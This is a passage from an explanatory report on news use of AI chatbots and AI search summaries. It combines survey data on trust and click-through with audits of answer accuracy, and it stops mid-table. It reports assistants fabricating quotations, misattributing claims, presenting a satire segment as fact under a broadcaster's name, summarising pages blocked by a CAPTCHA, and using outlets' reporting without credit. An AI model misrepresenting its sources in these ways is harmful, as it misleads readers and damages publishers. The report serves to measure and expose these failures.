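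A click doesn't mean that somebody checked anything, either. With the summary hidden, people in the experiment opened more pages, but they had no summary to check against them. They were relying directly on a source, often the first one in the list, and some of those sources will have been wrong. Surveys can ask people why they did or didn't click, but the answers depend on what people remember about their clicking.

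At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information in general. People who had kept their summaries and people who had lost them gave almost the same rating. This was the only question about trust, so the study did not measure how much participants trusted the sites they had stopped visiting.

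## Readers who get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that studies journalism, asks people about both trust and clicking in its annual Digital News Report. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned nearly 100,000 people online in January and February, about 2,000 in each of 48 countries and territories. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), covers what the Institute calls chatbots, meaning assistants that people open for themselves, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The Institute's questions about chatbots exclude AI Overviews.

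### Who uses them

In 2026, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. Use was highest among the youngest adults (17%) and lowest among the oldest (5%). It doubled in a year to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, but Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports that it stayed at 4% in Britain and 6% in the United States.

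People who already follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it. In its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), the Reuters Institute sorts respondents by how often they get news and how much it interests them, and calls the keenest group "news lovers". Of these, 18% used a chatbot for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. News lovers are 22% of all respondents but 38% of chatbot news users. The Institute therefore describes chatbot users as "power news consumers" who visit many outlets. That is true on average, but about six in ten are not news lovers.

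Most people who get news from chatbots also get it from social media or video networks. Those networks provide news to 54% of respondents, and adding chatbots raises the total to only 56%. Since 10% use chatbots for news, roughly eight in ten of them must also get news from the networks.

This pattern suggests that chatbots add to other sources rather than replace them, but the survey can't confirm this because it compares different people at one moment. Someone who used to read six outlets and now reads four and uses a chatbot would still look like an unusually keen reader. The share of people who use news websites and apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026, but too few people rely on chatbots to account for much of the drop.

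### Trust and use

Among respondents, 20% trust the news they get, or would get, from chatbots, while 37% say they trust most news most of the time. The 20% figure mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots for news, of whom 17% trust news from chatbots. Among people who do use chatbots for news, 44% trust it.

The figures of 44% for trust in chatbot news among its users and 37% for trust in news among everybody do not show that chatbot users trust chatbots more than news outlets. Trust in news has held up better among news lovers, who are over-represented among chatbot users. Chatbot answers also often name the outlets they draw on, so some of the 44% may have meant that they trust those outlets, and others that they trust the chatbot's account of what the outlets reported. Many of the other 56% may be neutral about chatbot news rather than distrustful.

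People who trust chatbots for news are much more likely to use them for it. About 4% of respondents both use and trust them, and about 15% trust them without using them. So roughly 22% of the people who trust chatbot news use it, compared with about 7% of the rest. Countries with more trust in chatbots also have more users.

Several explanations fit these numbers. People may start using a chatbot because they already trust it, or they may try it and come to trust it because they find its answers good. Some may have stopped using a chatbot after catching it inventing a quotation, which would leave mostly satisfied people among the users and add disappointed people to the non-users. Or another factor, such as comfort with new technology, may make people more likely both to trust chatbots and to use them. YouGov interviewed each person once, so the survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers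 would need to follow the same people over time to see whether trust or use changed first, or give chatbots to a randomly chosen group.

The Reuters Institute found a weaker link between trust and use for social media than for chatbots. It attributes this to people coming across news on social media while doing something else, whereas they have to decide to ask a chatbot. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, makes the same point in the Reuters Institute's podcast episode *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). The difference fits the idea that trust comes first, but it fits the dropout explanation equally well, because people who stop trusting a chatbot can stop asking it for news, while those who stop trusting news on Facebook will still see it among their friends' photographs.

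### Why 4% and 42% are both right

In 27 of the countries, YouGov asked how often people click through to the original news source. Among all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news, 4% said they always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Among people who use each one for news, the shares are much closer.

| Route to news | Always or often click through, of all respondents | Always or often click through, of those who use the route for news | Share of respondents who use the route for news |
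|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 4% | 42% | 9% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% | about 43% (calculated) |
| Social media | 17% | 36% | about 47% (calculated) |

The first figure in each row is the product of the other two. For chatbots, 9% × 42% is 3.8%, which rounds to 4%. The last column for search and social media comes from dividing the first by the second. In South Korea, 14% use chatbots for news and 56% of those say they always or often click through. Multiplying these gives the published 8% of all South Koreans.

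Some news coverage mixed up the two bases. PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* (2026) reported "click-through rates of 4%" among chatbot users, compared with 19% from search. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gave the right base and said that the small number of users partly explains the gap, but ran the figures under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". The number of users explains nearly all of the gap. If as many people used chatbots for news as use search engines, and 42% of them clicked through, the figure for the whole population would be about 18%, close to the 19% for search. Tobitt correctly reported the 42% as what chatbot news users said about themselves.

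The 4% matters to a publisher who wants to know how much of the public might regularly arrive from a chatbot. It is of little use for understanding what an individual reader does with an answer, which the 42% describes.

The Reuters Institute warns against comparing the 42% directly with the figures for search and social media, because the three groups of users differ. Keen news readers are probably more likely to open articles wherever they find them. If so, chatbots might be discouraging clicks from people who would otherwise click often, since chatbot users report clicking no more often than search users. Testing this would require asking the same people about both chatbots and search, and even then the data would be self-reported.

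### What people say and what logs record

Browsing logs show far fewer clicks than people report. The closest comparison is for AI answers on search pages, which the Institute covered in a separate survey. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States) in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, 8% said they always click through to its sources, 25% often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

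Simon and colleagues describe these answers as broadly in line with web-tracking data, citing the Pew Research Center's study, but the two sets of figures agree only in showing that most people usually don't click. Pew recorded a click on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. If the 8% who said "always" did click every time, and saw as many summaries as everybody else, they alone would produce clicks in 8% of visits.

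Part of the gap probably comes from memory and pride. People remember an article they opened better than the dozens of answers they read without opening a link, and they think a careful person should check sources. Words like "often" are also vague. Someone who opens a link in one answer out of ten may call that often, especially if those are the answers that matter most to them.

The measures also count different things. A survey gives each person equal weight, while a log of visits gives more weight to frequent searchers, who may click less. Pew's logs cover every kind of search by Americans, including trivial ones that people wouldn't think of when asked about sources. Some respondents may also have counted clicks on the ordinary links below the summary, which Pew recorded in another 8% of visits. That would shrink the gap but not close it, since a third of respondents said they click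 always or often. People who join online survey panels tend to be better educated and more politically active than the public, and may click more.

These logs suggest that the 42% figure is much too high if read as the share of answers that lead to a click. None of them covers ChatGPT or the other standalone chatbots, so they can't be used to correct that figure.

News searches show a similar mismatch. The share of people under 35 who call search their main gateway to news fell by only three percentage points in the 2026 report, and the share among older people did not change. Yet figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, which the Reuters Institute also quotes, show that Google's organic search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. People may still start with Google but open fewer pages. The Chartbeat figures also supersede an October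 2025 remark by Simon and colleagues that the losses publishers feared had not yet reached the industry as a whole.

### What readers ask for, and why they click

The most common use of chatbots for news is to ask a follow-up question, which 42% of users had done. Users had also asked for the latest news (35%), for a summary of a story (34%), about a news source (33%) and for a story to be made easier to understand (30%). Follow-up questions were the most common use in 33 of the 45 countries where YouGov asked about uses. In South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to news aggregators, the most common request was for the latest news, while in Britain and Canada it was for a summary.

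Someone who asks a chatbot for the latest news might otherwise have opened a news site or an aggregator, so the chatbot replaces another route to the same articles. Someone who asks a follow-up question, such as why a court ruled as it did, may have already visited the outlet and read its article. But the chatbot's answer may draw on other sources, and the reader may come away thinking that the outlet reported something it never did.

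Among chatbot users who click through, 51% say they do it for more detail. This is the most common reason for every route, but the share is higher among people who click from search (59%) and social media (60%), probably because a chatbot has already given its users much of the detail. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to say they want to verify the news (44%) or find out more about the source (43%).

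Coverage overstated this difference too. PPC Land wrote that chatbot users click primarily to verify information or to learn about the publication, but more of them click for detail. The Decoder called them "far more likely" than other users to check facts or sources, but the Institute found differences of nine points or less between the three routes and called them quite small.

Even a modest difference in why readers click through to an article matters, because each reason suggests whom they trust. A reader who opens an article to check a chatbot's answer treats the article as the better authority and so still trusts the outlet. A reader who clicks for more detail has probably already accepted the answer. Someone who clicks to find out about the source is still judging outlets personally. A publisher's analytics software records all three clicks the same way.

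### Asking a chatbot to judge a source

The 33% of users who ask chatbots about sources may include many who are not asking whether a source is reliable. The chapter describes this use as asking a chatbot to assess a source's reliability, but Tobitt gives the option as asking it "to find or evaluate a news source". Simon and colleagues used the same wording in 2025, when 37% of AI news users chose it. The option covers asking for a good newspaper on Polish politics as well as asking whether a particular website can be believed, so 33% is an upper limit on the share who asked about reliability. That 33% of users is only about 3% of the whole public.

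In 2025, the share was 46% among AI news users aged 18 to 24, a group of only 86 people, and 32% among those aged 55 and over. In 2026, the use ranked higher in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in countries with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania, than it did elsewhere.

Suppose a reader sees a report on an unfamiliar website that a local hospital is about to close, and asks a chatbot whether the site is reliable. A reader who asked only for a summary could still decide whether to trust the outlet. This reader leaves that decision to the chatbot too, and so gives up one of the few checks a layperson can make without knowing the subject.

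Asking a chatbot whether a news outlet is reliable can be reasonable. Nobody has personal experience of every outlet, and Hardwig's patient does the same when asking another doctor about a cardiologist. In a country where the government pressures newspapers, a chatbot may give a fairer account of their owners and records than the newspapers do. The Reuters Institute points out that publishers are badly placed to offer such assessments themselves because they have an interest in the verdict.

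Asking a chatbot whether a site is reliable is less useful when the same chatbot also chooses and summarises the sources. If it overrates an unreliable site, it may cite the site in its answers and then call it reliable when the reader asks. The second answer feels like an independent check, but it repeats the mistake behind the first. A reader who found a story on social media and then asks a chatbot about the site gets at least some outside opinion. Asking where the site gets its information and opening those pages gives the reader more to go on.

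A chatbot's judgment of a news outlet is also likely to be least reliable where the reader needs it most. The model depends on what others have written about the outlet, and for a small local site there may be almost nothing. Where a government controls much of the press, some of what has been written will be the government's own view. Magnus's warning about spot checks applies here too, since a chatbot that judges famous newspapers well may still misjudge an obscure one.

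The survey doesn't record whether people followed the verdicts they received. People who regularly read several outlets might treat the chatbot's verdict as one opinion among many, while those who seldom read news have less to compare it with.

### Trust in AI search answers

Many more people see AI answers on search pages than use a chatbot for news. In the 2025 survey, 54% had seen one of these answers in the past week, and 19% were not sure. In a given week, 34% used a standalone AI tool and 6% used one for news. The share who had seen AI search answers was 70% in Argentina but 29% in France, where Google had not introduced AI Overviews.

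Of the people who had seen an AI search answer, 50% trusted such answers and 20% distrusted them. Even in Britain, the least trusting of the six countries, 40% trusted them and 32% distrusted them. Yet only 6% of all British respondents in 2026 trusted news from chatbots. The questions differ in several ways, since the first was put only to people who had seen the answers and covered any subject. The difference may also arise partly because people who already trust Google extend some of that trust to an answer at the top of its search page.

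Among people who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The overall figure was 33%, so the share among those who neither trusted nor distrusted them, or didn't know, must also have been about 20%. People who doubt an answer therefore don't seem to turn to its sources, and may instead scroll down to the ordinary results.

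Simon and colleagues offer two explanations for why trust and clicking go together. People who trust an answer may use its links to read further, or people who click may come to trust the answers because the pages match them. In the first case, clicking does little to protect readers from a wrong answer, since they aren't looking for mistakes. In the second, it gives them real grounds for trust, provided that they compare the page with the answer instead of just noting that it exists. Age doesn't explain the pattern, because the youngest and oldest groups differ by only eight points in trust and about 11 in clicking. Curiosity might explain some of it, and so might a habit of giving agreeable answers to survey questions.

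This does not necessarily conflict with the 2026 finding that chatbot users are relatively likely to click to verify, because the two surveys concern different products and the 2026 question about reasons covers only people who click. A person can also trust AI answers in general and still check one about a medicine. Many respondents in 2025 said in their own words that, for health and politics, they treated the AI answer as a first pass and then looked at another source.

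People said they trusted AI answers mostly because they were fast and convenient, and because they believed AI draws on vast amounts of material. Speed is a good reason to use a tool but not to believe its answers. Simon and colleagues compare this behaviour to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough instead of searching for the best. Settling for a good enough answer is sensible when someone wants a recipe, but riskier when they want to know what a politician said.

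People are much warier of having AI write the news. In the 2025 survey, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist. The next survey, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covered the same six countries and added Australia, Finland and Norway. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the share comfortable with fully AI-made news was again 12%, while 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. News outlets are also adding their own AI text. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

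Most people would probably not call a chatbot's answer about an election "news made entirely by AI", because they assume that journalists did the reporting and the chatbot passed it on. That assumption is correct only to the extent that the answer matches what the journalists reported.

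## How faithfully assistants report their news sources

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a large test of whether AI assistants' answers match what journalists have reported. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that their journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. In a July 2026 audit of browser summaries by Xia and colleagues, the original article supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary. This figure looks far more reassuring, but it measures supported sentences rather than flawed answers, and much of the contrast disappears when both studies are measured by answer.

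### The broadcasters' test

The broadcasters chose 30 questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put each question to the free version of each assistant in a new conversation. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria without knowing which assistant had written each one. They counted an issue as significant if it had a material effect, such as an error that could seriously mislead a reader.

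| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the sources given support the claims (an answer with no direct link also failed) | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotations match the source | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether it is clear which statements are someone's opinion | 6% |
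| Editorialising | Whether the answer adds opinions and attributes them to the broadcaster | 6% (of answers that used the broadcaster's content) |

With minor issues included, 81% of the answers had some problem.

Gemini did much worse than the others, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the difference was in sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing issues would have been 18% instead of 31%. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, but Gemini's answers were much harder to trace to a source. In 42% of them, there was no link to a specific page, and in 54%, a phrase such as "according to Radio France" came with no link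 or with a link to somebody else's page.

Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer that named Francis as the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. Perplexity's account of a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else.

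Some answers misled readers mainly through what they left out. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which implies about one in nine. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

### An answer that relied on a comedy segment

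On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that, according to a Radio France segment, he allegedly had, and it repeated the segment's lewd joke about his right arm. The segment was satire, which the answer did not mention.

The link beside the claim led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini also gave a quotation that differs from Radio France's transcript. It then said that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists, and credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributes the view to "some media outlets" and cites an article in Le Monde. A reader who wanted to know who held this view would have had to find the Wikipedia page, follow its footnote and pay to read the article.

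Gemini made errors at several steps in producing this answer, retrieving an unsuitable source, altering a quotation while writing and attaching the wrong link. A reader who opened the link could have seen that it was the wrong one, but not that the segment was a joke. The answer also carried Radio France's name, and the Radio France journalist who rated it objected that Gemini was passing on false information under that name.

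### The prompt and the raters

The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, because they wanted to see how assistants treat their journalism. The EBU suggests that this may be why Gemini so often named a broadcaster without linking to it. If so, the 54% overstates how often ordinary users would see this fault, since few people begin a question that way. The request does not obviously explain why 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link.

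Other features of the design probably helped the assistants. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. The organisers also picked questions that most of the broadcasters had already covered and fixed the list well in advance, so few of the stories were still breaking. They did not try to trick the assistants.

The journalists who rated the answers knew the stories well, which makes them good judges of missing context. They also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the EBU used the findings to call for action from regulators. Hardwig allows a layperson to discount an expert who has something to gain, but here it makes more sense to look at the evidence the experts gave. The report prints many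 of the answers alongside the raters' objections, and readers who aren't journalists can check some of these themselves, such as the objection to an answer that named a dead pope as the current one.

The raters' strictness is harder to check. Project teams at each broadcaster reviewed the issues that the journalists had marked as significant, and a central team made a further check, so overly harsh ratings were more likely to be caught than missed errors. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, too wide a range to be due to chance alone with roughly 120 answers each. Differences between languages and between raters may each explain part of it, but the EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The journalists also didn't rate news articles on the same scale, so there is no error rate for human journalism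 to compare with the 45%.

### Summaries of a single article

Summarizing an article open in a web browser is an easier task, because the reader has already chosen the article. Xia and colleagues gathered 15,000 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in Google Chrome (whose summaries come from Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's browser Comet, and requested a summary as a user would. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total.

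GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. The article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out the other 14.7%, which the researchers call unverifiable. The share of supported sentences was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. Within each browser, accuracy was nearly the same for left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

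To classify the errors, people read 880 of the sentences, from 90 summaries, and found 163 that the article contradicted or did not confirm. The largest group, 51 sentences, misattributed something. For instance, one summary said that rights advocates and local officials expected about 200 immigration agents to begin raids in Chicago, when only one advocate had given that figure. Another 37 overstated or over-interpreted what the article implied. Some of the errors were harmless, such as the 19 sentences that added true background missing from the article. One sentence counted as a contradiction because it gave the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci, which the article had gotten wrong.

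Nine of the 880 sentences, about 1%, were invented outright. Each came from a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invented claim. Anyone who reads several summaries a day can therefore expect to come across invented claims fairly often.

The accuracy figures also leave out a troubling failure, where Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary while a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, was blocking the page. Xia and colleagues discarded more than 600 Chrome summaries because the screen showed a CAPTCHA. Readers rarely ask for a summary of a page they can't see, but when they do, the result may look like any other summary.

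### Counting sentences and counting answers

Google's AI Overviews resemble assistants in that software chooses the sources. The EBU left them out because Google often showed no Overview for its news questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an Overview for 7,583. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

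The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, and the sources conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Support was highest in health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), where mistakes can do serious harm.

The 11.0% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube and other social or video sites, so a claim that came from a video there could be counted as unsupported. If all the claims counted as unsupported in Overviews that cited these sites were actually supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated it, because the forecast had often changed by the time the software fetched the page. But a claim counted as supported if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Just over half of the searches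 were about sport, so the result is only a rough guide to claim support in news answers.

Unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same Overviews, so 42% of Overviews had none. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, and if 11% of claims had failed independently of one another, only 22% of Overviews would have been free of unsupported claims. The table below presents the three audits' results in a comparable form. The shares for the browsers and the Overviews are 100% minus the published shares of fully supported texts.

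| Audit | When the answers date from | Parts with a problem | Whole answers with at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, four assistants | May to June 2025 | not counted | 81% (45% with a significant one) |
| Xia and colleagues, Comet | February to March 2026 | 17% of sentences | 58% |
| Xia and colleagues, Edge | February to March 2026 | 12% of sentences | 75% |
| Xia and colleagues, Chrome | February to March 2026 | 23% of sentences | 88% |
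| Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews | March to April 2026 | 11% of claims | 58% |

The table understates how much better the browser summaries were than the assistants' answers, because the browser audit counted a sentence as a problem if it had one loose word or one true extra detail. The journalists would have ignored most of these and classed some as minor issues. The other two audits have no figure comparable to the 45% because neither rated how serious each error was.

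The use of a model as rater explains less than it might seem. GPT-5.5's labels matched human ones for 94% of the 880 sentences, while two people who labelled some of the same sentences agreed with each other on 87%. The bigger difference is that the raters judged different things. A model that compares a sentence with a page can check whether the words match, but it won't detect that the page is a comedy script unless someone asks it to check, and the comparison doesn't show what the summary omits. The journalists judged those things too, and they compared the answers with the facts as well as with the sources. Xia and colleagues measured only faithfulness to the article (f in the formula for relayed claims), so a summary that repeated an article's mistake would score as accurate.

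### Finding the right article

To answer an open question about the news, an assistant first has to find the right article. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants do this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages and put them to six models with web search. The questions were about details such as a figure or a place, which a model could rarely know without finding the article.

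Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4%, GPT-5 at 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini at 69.0%. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to retrieve the right source or the relevant part of it. When a model found a correct source, it nearly always answered correctly. This fits the idea that browser summaries contain few serious errors partly because the reader has already done the searching.

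The scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, since real readers don't give them five options to choose from and BBC articles are unusually easy to find online. When the researchers repeated the test for one day without the options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the best systems and by 16 or 17 on average.

The models did worst in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. When they answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and Wikipedia's details often differed from those in the local report. Similarly, the broadcasters found in 2025 that answers in English were more likely to include links than answers in other languages.

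Models were weakest when the question contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in some of the questions, as a reader who half remembered a story might, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most easily misled model answered as if the false detail were true 64% of the time. Xia and colleagues' tests of browsers did not measure this, because a request to summarise a page contains no claim that could be wrong.

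### What has improved and what has not

The clearest evidence of progress comes from the BBC, which took part in two rounds of testing. Its journalists found a significant issue in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from May and June 2025, a fall too large to put down to chance. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

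The rounds also differed in ways that make the comparison rough. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made improvement harder, but the second set of questions included fewer breaking stories, which should have made it easier. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

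Some failures have become less common. Between the BBC's first and second rounds, the number of answers without a direct link to any source fell from 25 to one, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected in 2026 cited at least one page. Scores above 90% in February 2026 suggest that assistants also handle the day's news much better than they did. Such results date quickly, as Gemini shows. It was the weakest assistant in the broadcasters' test, but less than a year later a newer Gemini model came first in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. That test scored the answers but did not check whether the links supported them.

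Every audit still finds claims that go a little beyond the source, such as claims in AI Overviews that are absent from the source and unverifiable sentences in browser summaries. Misattribution persists too, and readers can hardly spot it because a sentence reads the same whether it credits the right person or the wrong one. Assistants also decline fewer questions. They refused 3% in the BBC's first round and only 0.5% in the larger 2025 test, even though some of those questions had no settled answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also concerns chatbots' misplaced confidence.

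Audits lag behind the products. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, which are newer than the models in the other audits but still date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. It scored each model's answers to about 3,000 political news prompts on source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality, using standards developed with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts. The models had different weaknesses, and one that scored well on facts did not necessarily score well on sources.

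Some of NewsBench's standards are lenient. A claim counts as false only if there is clear evidence against it, and an answer that cites nothing gets no sourcing score instead of a zero. Under the second rule, many of Gemini's 2025 answers without links would not have counted in the sourcing results.

In summer 2026, NPR, an American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. NPR was one of the 22 broadcasters in the 2025 test, so at least one of them has also published results that favour the chatbots.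 A chatbot that recognises known falsehoods can still report articles inaccurately.

### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can get every fact right and still differ from the article in tone. Xia and colleagues had models rate the articles and the summaries for political slant, anger and fear. The table gives the share of texts in which each was present, calculated from their published counts.

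| Present in the text | Original articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right slant | 39% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| Anger | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Fear | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

Anger fell most in every browser. Slant fell a good deal in Edge but hardly at all in Comet, so the researchers' general finding that summaries reduce political bias depends heavily on the product. The ratings are also approximate, since the model's slant rating matched a human reader's on 80 of the 100 texts the researchers checked.

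Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. The articles themselves may partly explain the gap. Xia and colleagues found that praise for a party usually depended on flattering wording, which a summary easily drops, while criticism more often consisted of specific charges that a summary has to report. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the other two browsers summarised the same articles and treated left and right about equally. Edge also explicitly offered a "neutral" summary more than three times as often for pro-Republican articles as for pro-Democratic ones.

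Summarizing an article sometimes made its tone darker. One article opened by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out, and the model rated them as more fearful, although they contained the same facts. In other cases, an article built up a criticism over many paragraphs, with replies from the other side, and the summary opened by stating the criticism bluntly.

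A calmer summary may help readers. Angry and partisan news can make people more hostile to the other party and puts some readers off the news altogether. Someone who wants to know what a new law does may prefer a summary without the loaded language. Xia and colleagues did not measure how summaries affect readers, so any benefit or harm is still a guess.

But tone also carries information. Readers can infer from an alarmed report that the journalist thinks something serious has happened, and from a sarcastic one that the writer doubts the official account. Summaries were also more impersonal than the original for 73% of articles with a personal tone. A summary of an opinion column can therefore read like a news report, even if each of its sentences matches one in the column.

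Tone also helps people judge an outlet. Someone who reads a partisan site directly soon notices how it writes about its opponents and can make allowances. If a browser rewrites that site's articles and a news agency's in the same even prose, the difference is harder to notice. The partisan site's choice of facts may be as one-sided as before, but readers no longer have its tone to alert them, so they may trust the site more than they would if they read it themselves. An outlet that has earned trust through careful wording also loses out, because its wording no longer sets it apart.

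Assistants answering open questions sometimes attribute opinions to news outlets that didn't express them. When asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, but SVT had only reported what critics said. A reader could conclude that SVT takes sides.

The Radio France answer shows how a change in tone can change meaning. Listeners knew from the programme's tone that the presenter was joking. Gemini kept much of her wording but put it in a serious paragraph about Elon Musk, where it read as evidence.

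## Which sources assistants choose and which they leave uncredited

Radio France could object to Gemini's answer about Elon Musk because the answer named Radio France. But an assistant can also use an outlet's reporting without naming the outlet. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) measured how often this happens to Canadian journalism. On 27 and 28 February 2026, the study put news questions to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, some with web search off and some with it on. A model can draw only on its training data unless search is on, which lets it also read the day's articles.

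### Answers from memory

Bridgman and Owen tested eight models without search, a small and a large one from each company. They picked 2,267 leading Canadian stories from January 2024 to February 2026, two in English and one in French for most days. They turned each headline into an ordinary question that didn't name the outlet and put it to all eight models. When a story dated from before a model's training ended, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% gave no source, not even a phrase like "Canadian media reported".

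The 74% is a generous count because it includes vague answers and the questions gave away some of the facts. One question mentioned that Rachel Notley had led Alberta's New Democrats for nearly ten years. OpenAI's small model also showed "partial knowledge" of 72% of stories that broke after its training ended, which it must have guessed. Asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began with a burst main, it described flash floods. The drop in accuracy on newer stories is better evidence that the models had learned from news reports. When stories were too recent for the training data, accuracy fell from 37% to 11% for the small models and from 48% to 7% for the large ones.

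The lack of sources in these answers is not surprising. Training leaves a model with facts but only a poor record of where each came from, as *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts, so a model could easily name the wrong outlet from memory. The researchers had also told the models to be concise, but that can't be the whole reason, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude wrote answers three to five times as long and still named no Canadian outlet as a source in ten trials.

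An assistant that can search the web can still answer from memory. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a Wired test in which several AI platforms answered questions about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some of the answers were wildly inaccurate.

### Answers from search

For the test with search, Bridgman and Owen chose 140 long articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. Most questions people ask don't mention an article, so in the basic version they asked only about the topic, such as what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto. They ran the full test only on the small models. A pilot with the larger ones found no clear difference in how often they named the outlet.

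| Model | Answer covered some of the article's distinctive reporting | Answer linked to any Canadian news site | Answer credited the outlet that published the article |
|---|---|---|---|
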